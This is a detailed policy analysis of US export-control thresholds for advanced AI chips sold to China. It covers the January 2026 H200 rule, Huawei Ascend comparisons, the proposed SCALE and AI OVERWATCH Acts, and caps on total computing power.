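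BIS does not seem to have been the obstacle. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) reports that deliveries were still negligible in July 2026, even though more buyers had licences. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, after Beijing began granting its own import permits case by case. The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026) adds that Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China, although the company went on to sell licensed chips there.

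Beijing set a lower limit than Washington. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that Chinese officials told companies in the summer that they could import limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and should prefer Chinese chips for inference. By November several large companies had about 10,000 each. If "several" means about five, some 50,000 chips had reached the mainland with permission, around 6 per cent of the American cap.

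US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster notes, so the roughly 600,000 H200s held there are already in China under that law. They would use up about two-thirds of the estimated cap.

The Hong Kong figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China in the two quarters to October came to at most $3.3 billion, or $5,500 per chip if they covered the whole stockpile. CNA reports that an eight-chip H200 server cost about $900,000 on China's unofficial market in October 2026, three times its price a year earlier. Even the earlier price was over $37,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. Either Nvidia has not yet booked the revenue for most of the stockpile, or the two people who gave the figure overstated it.

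The price rise shows that Chinese companies wanted far more H200s than they could get. They also bought weaker chips in large numbers. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. The limit of 21,000 had no bearing on that order. Assuming a TPP of 4,000 per card, the order would provide as much processing power as about 760,000 H200s.

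Nvidia stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips in November. It had asked to sell the next generation, Blackwell, but never got permission, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

### Where each reference point would put the line

The table lists the chips relevant to this choice. The scores come from the makers' published speeds, and the last column compares each chip with Rubin.

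| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Share of Rubin's TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 2% |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4,000 | 6% |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,500 | 3,200 | 9% |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | 11% |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | 15% |
| Nvidia B200 | 40,000 | 8,000 | 29% |
| Nvidia B300 | about 56,000 | 8,000 | 40% |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 | 22,000 | 100% |

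Rubin belongs at the bottom of this table because Nvidia now sells it in volume. In its first quarter of production shipments, which ended on 25 October 2026, it brought in nearly $20 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

Applying the reference points to these chips gives the following thresholds for December 2026:

| Reference point | Threshold (TPP) | Best American chip in the table that it allows |
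|---|---|---|
| Two generations behind the frontier | about 15,800 | H200 |
| The same share of the frontier as in October 2022 (30%) | about 42,500 | B200 |
| Level with Huawei's best chip from Chinese factories | 8,000 | H20 |
| Level with Huawei's best chip, counting foreign dies | about 12,500 | H20 |
| Level with Huawei's plan for early 2027 (the 960DT) | 16,000 | H200 |
| A dangerous capability | No single figure | Depends on the use and the number of chips |

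Keeping exports two generations behind the frontier and keeping the 2022 ratio give thresholds that differ by almost a factor of three. The first rule would still block the B200, while the second would allow it. Counting generations is safer when the frontier has just taken a big step, but manufacturers decide what counts as a generation, so a percentage leaves less room for argument.

Thresholds based on Huawei's chips change more slowly, and they depend on whether officials count the 910C, which contains foreign dies and memory. For now, the thresholds would block exports of the H200 either way. The January rule set its TPP limit at more than two and a half times the 950's level, a large margin for a policy of selling slightly better chips.

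In memory bandwidth, however, the H200 is only 20 per cent faster than the 950DT. Huawei plans to release the 960DT in early 2027 with a bandwidth of 9,600 gigabytes per second, well over the American limit of 6,500. The chip's TPP of 16,000 would stay under the limit of 21,000. If Huawei delivers the chip on time and in volume, the memory bandwidth part of the January limit will go out of date before the TPP part.

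No comparable line exists for a dangerous capability, because most of the uses that worry officials depend on how many chips a buyer has. Khawam writes that the 900,000 H200s under the cap would be enough to train models as good as the leading American ones. That would be nearly as true of twice as many chips with half the TPP each.

### How fast the number moved

The performance threshold in American rules rose 4.4-fold, from 4,800 in October 2022 to 21,000 in January 2026. That is equivalent to doubling about every 1.5 years, close to the 1.43 years that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for data-centre chips. BIS seems to have been following the frontier of chip performance.

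The match is mostly a coincidence, because the first number set the level above which a licence is required, which is still 4,800, and the second is part of the policy for reviewing licence applications. A fairer comparison is the level above which BIS normally refuses a licence. That level rose from 4,800 to 21,000, but only for chips shipped from the United States under all the conditions above, and it rose in one step to fit two existing products.

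A Chinese buyer would hardly have noticed an increase. In mid-2023 Nvidia could sell the H800 to China without a licence. In 2026 the H200 had the same TPP as the H800 and faster memory, but selling it to China involved much more paperwork.

The January limit quickly fell further behind the frontier, from 38 per cent of the B300's TPP when BIS published it to 15 per cent of Rubin's by the autumn. Officials using the frontier as their reference point would already have had to raise it, though how often they should reset such a limit is a separate decision.

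### The performance gap

Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated how much the H200 decision narrowed the gap between American and restricted buyers. For each year they took the Nvidia data-centre chip with the highest TPP on sale in the United States and divided its score by that of the best Nvidia chip that the rules allowed for export:

gap = highest TPP available in the United States ÷ highest TPP allowed for export

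The best chip in the United States in 2025 was the B300, with a TPP of about 56,000. Before the United States allowed exports of the H200, the best exportable chip was the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, so the gap was 23.6 times. Allowing the H200, with a TPP of 15,800, reduced the gap to 3.54 times. The 2022 rule would have left the same gap by 2025, since the H800 and the H200 have the same TPP.

They also expressed the gap in time. With the H20, restricted buyers were limited to performance that Nvidia had surpassed in 2020, and with the H200, to performance it had surpassed in 2024.

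The gap is even smaller per dollar. The B300 offered 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20, but only 2.57 times as much as the H200. These figures rest on uncertain list prices. If a Chinese buyer paid the full 25 per cent tariff that Washington charges on these chips, the B300's advantage over the H200 would rise to about 3.2 times.

The gaps depend on which chips are compared. Excluding the B300's fast 4-bit arithmetic, which the H200 has no special hardware for, they would be 15.2 and 2.3. Del Sozzo and colleagues also considered only Nvidia's chips. The rule also allows AMD's MI325X, and including it would reduce the gap from 3.54 to 2.7. Rubin, however, widens the gap with the H200 to 8.9 without any change in policy.

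A larger problem is that Del Sozzo and colleagues explicitly assume nobody outside American control sells a comparable chip. Huawei was already selling the 910C in 2025, and they describe the H200 as only marginally more powerful. For a Chinese company that could buy a 910C, the H200 decision narrowed the gap from about 4.5 times to 3.54, far less than the fall from 23.6. For a company that could not get enough 910Cs, the H200 mattered because it added to the supply of chips, and a ratio between two single chips cannot measure supply.

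## Deciding how the number will change

Thresholds that go out of date as quickly as the January 2026 limits need repeated revision. BIS can revise them whenever it chooses, review them on fixed dates, or follow a formula. Another option is for Congress to require a say in each change.

| Method | Who decides | On what evidence | Predictability for industry | Time a change takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
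| Officials choose | BIS, often on the President's instructions | Anything officials find relevant, published or not | Poor | Five weeks in January 2026, but BIS has left the 4,800 threshold alone for over four years |
| Set reviews | BIS, on known dates | An estimate prepared for the review | Companies know when the number may change but not by how much | Up to the interval between reviews |
| Formula | Legislators or officials write the formula, and officials supply the estimates | Whatever the formula calls for | Good if the estimates are public | Up to about 15 months under the SCALE Act |
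| Legislature's consent | Congress, or officials who must first report to it | A report to Congress | Good, because the numbers rarely move | At least two years under the AI OVERWATCH Act |

### When officials choose

BIS works this way now. It doesn't have to publish a proposal first, so it can respond within weeks to a product that nobody expected. A formula written in 2023 around TPP and performance density would have allowed exports of the H20.

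Officials can also change their minds quickly. Feith points out that the administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. Chinese chips hardly changed in those three months, so new evidence about foreign designers can't explain the reversal. At other times officials are slow. Nvidia had been selling the H20 for over a year before the government blocked it.

The public often learns about licensing decisions late. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the records six months later. Chipmakers plan products years ahead and can't base those plans on decisions that become public this late.

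### Set reviews

BIS could instead review its thresholds every year, as Goodman and colleagues recommended for computers. But these reviews have little force unless officials must publish their decision and the estimates behind it each time, even if they change nothing.

The interval between reviews should depend on how fast chips improve. At the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found for data-centre chips, performance grows 2.6-fold in two years, so a threshold tied to those chips needs a review at least every year.

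Announcing review dates in advance also has a drawback. If buyers expect a tighter threshold, they import as much as they can before the review, as Chinese companies did with high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 control took full effect.

### The rolling technical threshold

In August 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to propose what he called a rolling technical threshold (House Select Committee on China, 2025). It would leave less to officials' judgment. American companies could sell China only chips that were "up to a marginal improvement" on the best chip China can make at home on a commercial scale. He argued against tying the limit to American products, for example by selling China the fourth-best American chip, because Chinese AI would then advance with every new Nvidia generation.

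Each year intelligence agencies would assess what Chinese factories can make, and BIS would use the assessments made with medium or high confidence. BIS would score chips on TPP, performance density, link speed and memory bandwidth. Chinese customers who rent chips from American cloud companies would face the same limit. Moolenaar also wanted a cap on China's total computing power.

The letter didn't define a marginal improvement or a commercial scale, and its four measures can lead to opposite conclusions. The H20 has less than a fifth of the TPP of Huawei's Ascend 910C but 25 per cent more memory bandwidth, so BIS could judge it either much worse or more than a marginal improvement, depending on which measure it uses. Moolenaar had opposed the return of H20 sales a month before the letter, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China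 Dependent on AI* (2025).

Density causes a different problem. Huawei's Ascend 950 has a TPP of 8,000 from two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, so its density is about 10. The H200's is about 19, because the factories that Nvidia uses fit more transistors into the same area. Even if a chip's TPP was already low enough, Nvidia could meet a density limit near 10 only by switching off much of a large die, as it did for the H20.

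### The SCALE Act

Moolenaar turned the idea into a bill in April 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *SCALE Act* (2026) supplies the numbers missing from the letter. It would work as follows:

1. Within 180 days of enactment, the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence publish measures for scoring AI chips. These must include processing power, link speed and memory. Anything too sensitive to publish goes into a classified annex for Congress.
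2. Within 90 days, they report to Congress on how many AI chips each restricted country makes and how good those chips are.
3. Commerce identifies the most capable chip that a Chinese or other restricted company designs and makes in China in "sustained serial production". The chip counts only if output could meet at least 25 per cent of the yearly demand for AI hardware from all restricted buyers.
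4. Within 365 days of enactment, and at least yearly after that, Commerce sets a ceiling no higher than 110 per cent of that chip's performance. It refuses licences for anything above the ceiling.
5. If no chip passes the volume test, Commerce refuses every licence.
6. Commerce can't lower the ceiling from one year to the next unless it tells Congress in writing that a specific security threat requires it.

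A chip below the ceiling would still need a licence. The exporter would have to make most of the certifications in the January 2026 rule, and the bill would not oblige Commerce to approve the sale. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026) adds that blacklisted Chinese companies would stay off limits.

### The volume test on real Ascend figures

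Two sets of figures allow a rough test of the bill. Epoch AI estimates how many of each Ascend model Huawei will make in 2026. For demand, Baptista and Pan report that, according to the research firm IDC, 2.008 million AI accelerators were shipped in China in the first half of the year.

Doubling IDC's count gives about 4 million chips for 2026. IDC's growth rates imply that about 1.9 million chips shipped in the first half of 2025. If the second half was similar, IDC's forecast of 19 per cent growth in 2026 gives about 4.5 million. To pass the test, Huawei would therefore have to make between 1 million and 1.13 million of one chip.

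| Chip | Output in 2026 | Share if demand is 4 million | Share if demand is 4.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 19% | 17% |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 11% | 10% |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 8% | 7% |
| 950PR and 950DT together | 1,070,000 | 27% | 24% |
| All Ascends | 1,500,000 | 37% | 33% |

No single model passes, so Commerce would have to refuse every licence, even for the H20. The 950PR and the 950DT have the same processor but different memory. If Commerce treated them as one product, they would pass on the lower estimate of demand and fail on the higher one. The ceiling in 2026 would therefore be a TPP of either 8,800 or zero, depending on what counts as one chip and on an estimate of market size that is uncertain by about 13 per cent.

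The answer would have been clearer in 2025. Huawei made about 610,000 910Cs that year, roughly 16 per cent of demand by the same calculation. An unknown share of them contained TSMC dies, which would not count because TSMC made them outside China.

The better chips due in 2027 probably wouldn't pass the volume test either. The Ascend 960DT needs high-bandwidth memory, and Chinese firms will probably make enough for only about 340,000 of them that year, less than a tenth of demand. Huawei can pass the test most easily with chips that use slow memory, so those chips would set the ceiling, not its best ones.

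One stated aim of the SCALE Act is to hold back Chinese chipmaking by "crowding out their domestic markets" with American hardware, which American companies can't do if Commerce refuses every licence. In both years the bill would have operated as a ban, leaving Huawei with the protected home market that critics of the controls complain about.

A small change to the volume test would make it less sensitive to how Huawei divides its production among models. Commerce could add up all the Chinese chips at or above a given performance level and find the highest level at which the total reaches 25 per cent of demand. In 2026 every Ascend on the list scores 8,000 or more, and together they meet at least a third of demand, so the ceiling would be 8,800. That result still depends on counting the 910Cs, some of which contain foreign dies.

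### Measuring demand

IDC's figure covers only chips shipped, but Huawei can't fill all its orders (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026; Tom's Hardware, *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, 2026). If Chinese companies' demand in 2026 is 6 million chips, even the two 950 models together would meet only 18 per cent of it.

The bill also treats a company anywhere as restricted if people or firms from China or another listed country own more than 10 per cent of it. Demand would therefore include what a Chinese cloud company buys for a data centre in Malaysia, which IDC's figure for China would leave out.

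Commerce could measure demand by value instead. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts the Chinese market at $50 billion. Those figures give all of Huawei's chips together a 24 per cent share. Huang has reasons to make the market sound large, but the comparison shows how easily the choice of units can move the result across the 25 per cent mark.

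A bigger flaw is that the control changes the demand figure. Nvidia shipped 678,000 of the chips in IDC's half-year count. If Washington had blocked all of those and nobody had replaced them, shipments would have run at about 2.7 million a year, and the 950PR alone would have met 28 per cent. So if Commerce measured demand by shipments, a total ban one year could qualify a Chinese chip the next, which would set the ceiling at 8,800. American sales up to that ceiling would enlarge the market again, and the Chinese chip might no longer qualify. Commerce would instead have to estimate what Chinese companies would buy if they could, which nobody can count.

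### When the best chip depends on the measure

The bill ties the ceiling to "the most capable" qualifying chip, but Huawei designs its chips in pairs in which neither chip leads on every measure. If the 950PR set the ceiling for 2026, American chips could have a memory bandwidth of up to 1,760 gigabytes per second, and Commerce would refuse the H20. If the 950DT set it, the limit would be 4,400, and the H20 would be within it.

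The two chips planned for 2027 differ even more. If both eventually reach the required volume, Commerce could choose the one with more processing power, choose the one with faster memory, or take the best figure from each.

| Basis for the ceiling | TPP limit | Memory bandwidth limit (GB/s) | H200 | AMD MI325X | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 960PR | 35,200 | 2,640 | Refused | Refused | Refused |
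| Ascend 960DT | 17,600 | 10,560 | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Best figure from each | 35,200 | 10,560 | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |

Setting the ceiling at the best speed and the best memory found on any Chinese chip is the most generous reading, and it would let Chinese companies buy a combination of the two that no Chinese chip offers. Basing the ceiling on a single chip is safer, but Commerce would still have to choose the chip.

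The list of measures is also unclear. The bill names "memory capacity bandwidth", which might mean how much data the memory holds, how fast it delivers data, or both. The committee's announcement calls it memory capacity. Commerce could settle the meaning when it first publishes the measures, but after that it couldn't change them until 24 months after its first report to Congress. Even then, the House Foreign Affairs Committee or the Senate Banking Committee could object in writing and stop Commerce from modifying or removing a measure. A court might refuse to enforce this committee veto, because in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one chamber of Congress overturn an official's decision.

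### Secret estimates and interested witnesses

Commerce would publish how it scores chips, but it would send its estimate of Chinese production to congressional committees, and the bill doesn't require it to publish that estimate. A chipmaker could therefore check the 110 per cent calculation but might be unable to check the estimate it is based on.

Secrecy wouldn't last long anyway. If the ceiling were set at 8,800, everybody, including Huawei, would know that American intelligence thinks the 950 has passed the volume test.

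Public estimates vary widely. Feith cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei's 2026 output will be equivalent to between 62,000 and 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. Moolenaar's letter relied on the Commerce Department's estimate for 2025, which was about a quarter of the number of Ascends Huawei shipped. That error wouldn't have changed the ceiling, since the 910C would have failed the volume test on either figure. But in a year when a chip was close to 25 per cent, an error a tenth as large could change the result.

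The companies that know the most also have reasons to misreport it. Tom's Hardware reported that Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Eric Xu, a Huawei chief, said Ascend chips had overtaken Nvidia's in Chinese sales. IDC put Nvidia ahead, with 34 per cent of shipments to Huawei's 28. The executives' statements may cover different periods or exclude chips that IDC counted. But under a rolling threshold, Nvidia would gain from exaggerated reports of Huawei's success, because a stronger Huawei raises the limit on what Nvidia can sell.

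Huawei would have a reason to exaggerate too, since it wants customers. Beijing's interest is less obvious. If it wanted American chips, it could try to raise the ceiling by inflating Chinese production figures, but it kept out most of the H200s that China could have had in 2026. Officials would do best to rely on evidence that neither company supplies, such as teardowns, satellite images and the import records of Huawei's suppliers.

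### Sudden jumps, and a ceiling that rarely falls

City News Service reports that Huawei's 960 series will have double the performance of the previous series. If the 960DT reached the required volume, the TPP ceiling would also double, from 8,800 to 17,600, and that one increase would put the H200 under the ceiling.

The change would also come late. Under the bill's deadlines, Commerce finishes its report about three months before it has to set the ceiling. If a chip reached volume just after one report, it could take up to a year for the next report and another three months for the new ceiling, or about 15 months in all. If Chinese chips were doubling in performance every year, the ceiling would by then be less than half the level of the best one. This delay does no harm if the government only wants to deny chips, but it defeats the aim of getting Chinese buyers to prefer American ones.

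Even the yearly schedule is uncertain. Each report is due after an "update" to the measures, but Commerce can't change the measures for two years. The committee promised regular updates in its announcement, so the drafters probably meant that Commerce should refresh the figures. The text should make that explicit.

The rule against lowering the ceiling gives companies some certainty, but it also keeps mistaken ceilings in place. In a December 2025 letter, the House Select Committee on China (2025) described Huawei's next chip from a Chinese factory as a step backward from the 910C. If Commerce had set a ceiling of 13,750 based on the 910C, and Huawei had then replaced that chip with the 950, the formula would give 8,800. The ceiling would still stay at 13,750, which is 72 per cent above the best chip in Chinese production, unless Commerce could name a specific threat.

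The bill doesn't settle what happens if a chip qualifies one year and nothing qualifies the next. Commerce would have to refuse every licence and also keep the ceiling from falling.

### Writing the numbers into law

Congress could also set the numbers itself. The U.S. Senate bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would do this with two lists of data-centre chips. Commerce would have to refuse every licence for a "restricted" chip. It could license a "covered" chip at least 30 days after certifying to two congressional committees that the buyer doesn't support the Chinese military and that the sale won't hurt American supply or the American lead in computing power. The wait would be 60 days if the certification arrived between 10 July and 7 September, when Congress takes its summer break.

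The covered list starts at the thresholds of the 2023 rule and adds three that BIS left out that year: a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second, a link speed of 1,100, or a combined total of 1,700. The restricted list starts at a TPP of 21,000, as in the January 2026 rule, and also includes chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 21 or more. The density test covers some chips that fall below the TPP limit. Nvidia builds the B200 from two dies of roughly 800 square millimetres each. A chip with one of these dies would have a TPP of about 20,000, just under the limit, but the bill would still block it because its density would be about 25.

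Under the bill, BIS could not change any of these numbers until 24 months after Commerce sent Congress its strategy on AI competition. Even then, BIS would have to find that the change did no harm to national security, and consult the committees and update the strategy 30 days in advance. It would also need a majority vote in the Operating Committee for Export Policy, where several departments settle disputes over export licences. The bill sets no deadline for the strategy. If the bill became law at the end of 2026 and Commerce took six months to submit the strategy, the earliest change would come in mid-2029.

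The freeze mostly keeps BIS from shortening the covered list. BIS could add chips by widening its own entries for advanced chips, because the list also includes anything it classifies there, but it couldn't remove any that exceed the numbers in the bill.

By mid-2029, if Huawei keeps to its plans, it will have been selling chips with a TPP of 32,000 for over a year and a half. American companies still couldn't sell China anything above 21,000. If Huawei can make those chips only in small numbers, as seems likely, the old limit would still keep a lot of computing power out of China. If it can make millions, the limit would only protect Huawei's sales, and BIS couldn't change it even if every official agreed.

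Congress moved commercial satellites onto the munitions list in 1998 and did not let the President take them off until the defence act for 2013. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman who voted for the 1998 move, calls the new chip bills a repeat of that mistake.

Supporters of the bill see slowness as a benefit. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* describes the aim as changing "who holds the pen", so that a president can't trade the controls away in a negotiation. The reversals of 2025 make this a serious argument, and Chinese negotiators would have less to gain by pressing Washington over chips. The drawback is that a mistaken number would also take longer to fix.

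### What the cutoff date prevents

The bill is stricter with chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, for which the restricted list starts at the 2023 thresholds instead of 21,000.

| Data-centre chip | On the market by 1 January 2026 | First marketed later |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 21,000 or more | Refused | Refused |
| TPP from 4,800 to under 21,000, density under 21 | Licence possible | Refused |
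| TPP under 2,400, density under 3.2, fast memory (such as the H20) | Licence possible | Licence possible |

Without the date, manufacturers would design chips to fall just below 21,000, as Nvidia did with the limits of 2022 and 2023. They could launch a new one every year, each with newer memory and faster links than the last. The date keeps new chips off the list of those between 4,800 and 21,000 that China can buy. The chips on the list get older every year, and manufacturers will eventually stop making any of them, so the control tightens without any decision by officials.

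The bill still has gaps. A manufacturer could design a successor to the H20 with much faster memory and ask for a licence. The bill also doesn't define when a revised chip counts as new, so Nvidia could argue that an H200 with better memory was still an H200. A company with nothing suitable on sale by the cutoff, such as a young chip designer, could never enter that part of the market.

The date would also undercut the SCALE Act if Congress passed both. The H200 exceeds the SCALE Act's ceiling of 8,800, so Nvidia would need a new chip to use the full allowance. The AI OVERWATCH Act would then block that chip because its TPP would be above 4,800.

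### The defence bill

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, and legislators attach other measures to it. The AI OVERWATCH Act took this route in 2026.

*US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version by 42 votes to 2 in January. In June its chairman offered the text as an addition to the House defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026) keeps the Senate bill's numbers, cutoff date and 24-month freeze. It would also let Congress block a licence by enacting a joint resolution within the 30 days. The President can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would usually need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a licence that his own officials had approved.

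The House passed its defence bill in July without comparable limits on chips, according to Kasanmascheff. Senator Jim Banks' office had announced on 14 July, in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), that the Senate's version included the act. The Senate voted 50 to 46 that day on taking up its bill, short of the 60 votes needed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

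The act was revived in November, after Huang resigned and then returned as Nvidia's chief executive. Eastland reported on 4 December that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to include the act in the final defence package. The package also included two other chip bills, on location tracking and chipmaking equipment, but not the SCALE Act. Congress had not yet passed the package, and negotiators had not released the text.

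Accounts of the final wording differ. Eastland describes a ban on chips of the B200's generation that would last at least 18 months, and in July Banks's office also gave the length as 18 months. Lau and colleagues describe the revised version as a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips. The bill introduced in April has no end date for restricted chips. An 18-month ban would make Congress or BIS reconsider the numbers by the middle of 2028, while a permanent one would stand until Congress voted to change it.

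Congress passes the defence act every year, so it could revise the thresholds annually. In practice, the chip measures depended on events such as the scandal at Nvidia.

As introduced, the bill would also cancel every existing licence for covered chips on the day it became law, including the approvals for nearly 880,000 chips. Companies would know the thresholds years ahead, but they would lose every sale they had arranged under the old ones.

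### A threshold that followed open models

BIS designed one limit that would have changed without an estimate of foreign output or a vote. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of advanced AI models as well as chips. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the control on weights covered models trained with 10^26 computing operations or more. It exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download, and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations.

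The 10^26 figure stayed fixed, but the exemption depended on how good open models were. Suppose the best open model was as good as a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. A company could then export a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations if it was weaker than the open model. When somebody released a better open model, the exemption would grow the same day, without an official having to act.

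This is the simplest form of foreign availability, and it avoids most of the SCALE Act's difficulties. Anyone can download the open model and test it, so intelligence agencies don't have to estimate its abilities and companies have little room to exaggerate them. Regulators would still have to define "less powerful", because a closed model that does worse on most tests might be better at a dangerous task such as finding software flaws. A company could also release an open model partly to free its slightly weaker closed models from controls, though a foreign buyer who already had the open model would gain little from them.

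The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply, so no exporter worked under the exemption. BIS also couldn't simply copy it for chips, because a single Chinese chip design can't supply every buyer in the world the way a single openly released model can.

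## Limiting total computing power as well as single chips

A threshold on single chips limits how powerful a chip a Chinese company can buy, but not how many it can buy. The company can buy more of a weaker chip, or rent better ones in another country. Officials and legislators have therefore designed several limits on total computing power. Most use aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all the chips counted.

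### Replacing one frontier chip with several weaker ones

The number of weaker chips a buyer needs to match a frontier chip's computing power is the ratio of the two chips' TPP scores. Nvidia's Rubin scores 140,000 and the H200 about 15,800, so it takes 8.9 H200s to match one Rubin. Running a finished model often depends more on memory bandwidth, and by that measure it takes 4.6 H200s. The table shows how many a buyer would need of two Nvidia chips that Washington has licensed for China.

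| | H200 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| To match the TPP of one B300 | 3.5 | 24 |
| To match the memory bandwidth of one B300 | 1.7 | 2 |
| To match the TPP of one Rubin | 8.9 | 59 |
| To match the memory bandwidth of one Rubin | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Power drawn by the chips that match one B300's TPP | 2.5 kW | 9.5 kW |

The power figures come from Nvidia's specifications. The B300 draws 1.4 kilowatts, so a buyer who uses H200s needs about 1.8 times as much electricity, and one who uses H20s needs almost seven times as much.

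Chips also spend more time waiting for each other when more of them work together. If slower links leave each H200 working only 80 per cent of the time, the buyer needs 4.4 of them to match each B300 instead of 3.5.

Breakdowns are another drawback, because one failed chip usually stops a whole training run until engineers restart it from the last saved copy. Meta reported that failures interrupted its training of Llama 3, on 16,384 H100s, about every three hours. Matching 16,384 B300s would take about 58,000 H200s. If each chip failed as often as Meta's did, the run would stop about every 50 minutes.

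A rich company can absorb these costs with H200s. Training a very large model on H20s would be very difficult, but running one would not, because two H20s together have the memory bandwidth of one B300.

The January 2026 rule caps shipments of each product at half of its American sales. The think tank CNAS (2026) calculated that the cap allows 850,000 H200s, assuming that Nvidia had sold two million and that 85 per cent went to American customers. If the American government approved every chip that the rule newly allows, the total would be equivalent to 2.3 million H200s.

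Weaker chips also add to China's total computing power. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, Chinese customers have ordered more than six million RTX Pro 5500 cards, at least twice what Nvidia could reportedly make in 2027. Similar cards are mostly useful for simpler work such as reading users' prompts, so they add less useful computing power than their TPP suggests.

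### Renting better chips abroad

A company in Beijing can send its data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there on B300s and download the result without importing any chips. BIS had earlier advised companies that selling computing capacity was not subject to its rules, because the seller ships nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

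ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips made up roughly a fifth of China's computing power in November 2026. It puts their share at a third in clusters suitable for training the most advanced models, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. In April, ChinaTalk had put the share of the total at more than a third, but it has since changed its model, so the two figures don't show that renting declined.

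ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative. It had to infer who the tenants are, and for the overseas sites it relied on Epoch AI's list of data centres, which would not include smaller or better hidden ones. Three data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold about 94 per cent of the capacity that Epoch AI tracks at foreign sites linked to Chinese tenants. This concentration makes enforcement easier, since inspectors could cover most of that capacity by visiting three sites.

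ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Approval would have roughly doubled the computing power that Chinese companies use abroad.

### Country allocations in the AI Diffusion Rule

The United States first tried to limit total computing power in January 2025, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The framework set no quantity limit on exports to the closest US allies and kept China and other embargoed countries under a presumption of denial. Most other countries got an allocation of 790 million TPP each for 2025 to 2027, about 50,000 H100s. The allocation was meant partly to stop chips from piling up in places where Chinese companies could rent or smuggle them.

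A fixed allocation covers fewer chips as chips improve. The same 790 million TPP would cover about 14,000 B300s or 5,600 Rubins, so a country could use up three years' allowance on 78 of Nvidia's 72-chip Rubin racks.

The rule also had a limit that would have lasted better. Large American cloud companies could apply for a general approval to build data centres that did not count towards the allocations, if they kept no more than 7 per cent of their computing power in any one of these countries. That limit rises with the company's total computing power, which the company already knows, so nobody has to estimate it.

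BIS never enforced the rule, so nobody knows how either limit would have worked in practice.

### A cap set as a share of American computing power

Alongside his rolling threshold, Moolenaar proposed capping China's total computing power at 10 per cent of America's, according to the House Select Committee on China. The SCALE Act, as he introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives, lowers the cap to 5 per cent.

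Under the bill, Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence would estimate four totals for each measure of performance:

- the AI hardware installed in China and the other restricted countries, whether made there or imported
- the hardware that their companies own or control elsewhere
- the hardware abroad that their companies can legally use by remote access
- the hardware in the United States that is for use there.

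They would add up the first three and express the sum as a percentage of the fourth. Commerce would then normally refuse any licence that would take the share above 5 per cent. For each measure, the room left for new exports is:

room = 0.05 × American total − total available to restricted countries

The cap needs no updating, because it rises whenever American companies install more chips. But this also means Chinese AI could advance with every American purchase, which is what Moolenaar disliked about a per-chip limit tied to American products. If a dangerous use needs a fixed amount of computing power, a cap set as a constant share will eventually exceed that amount.

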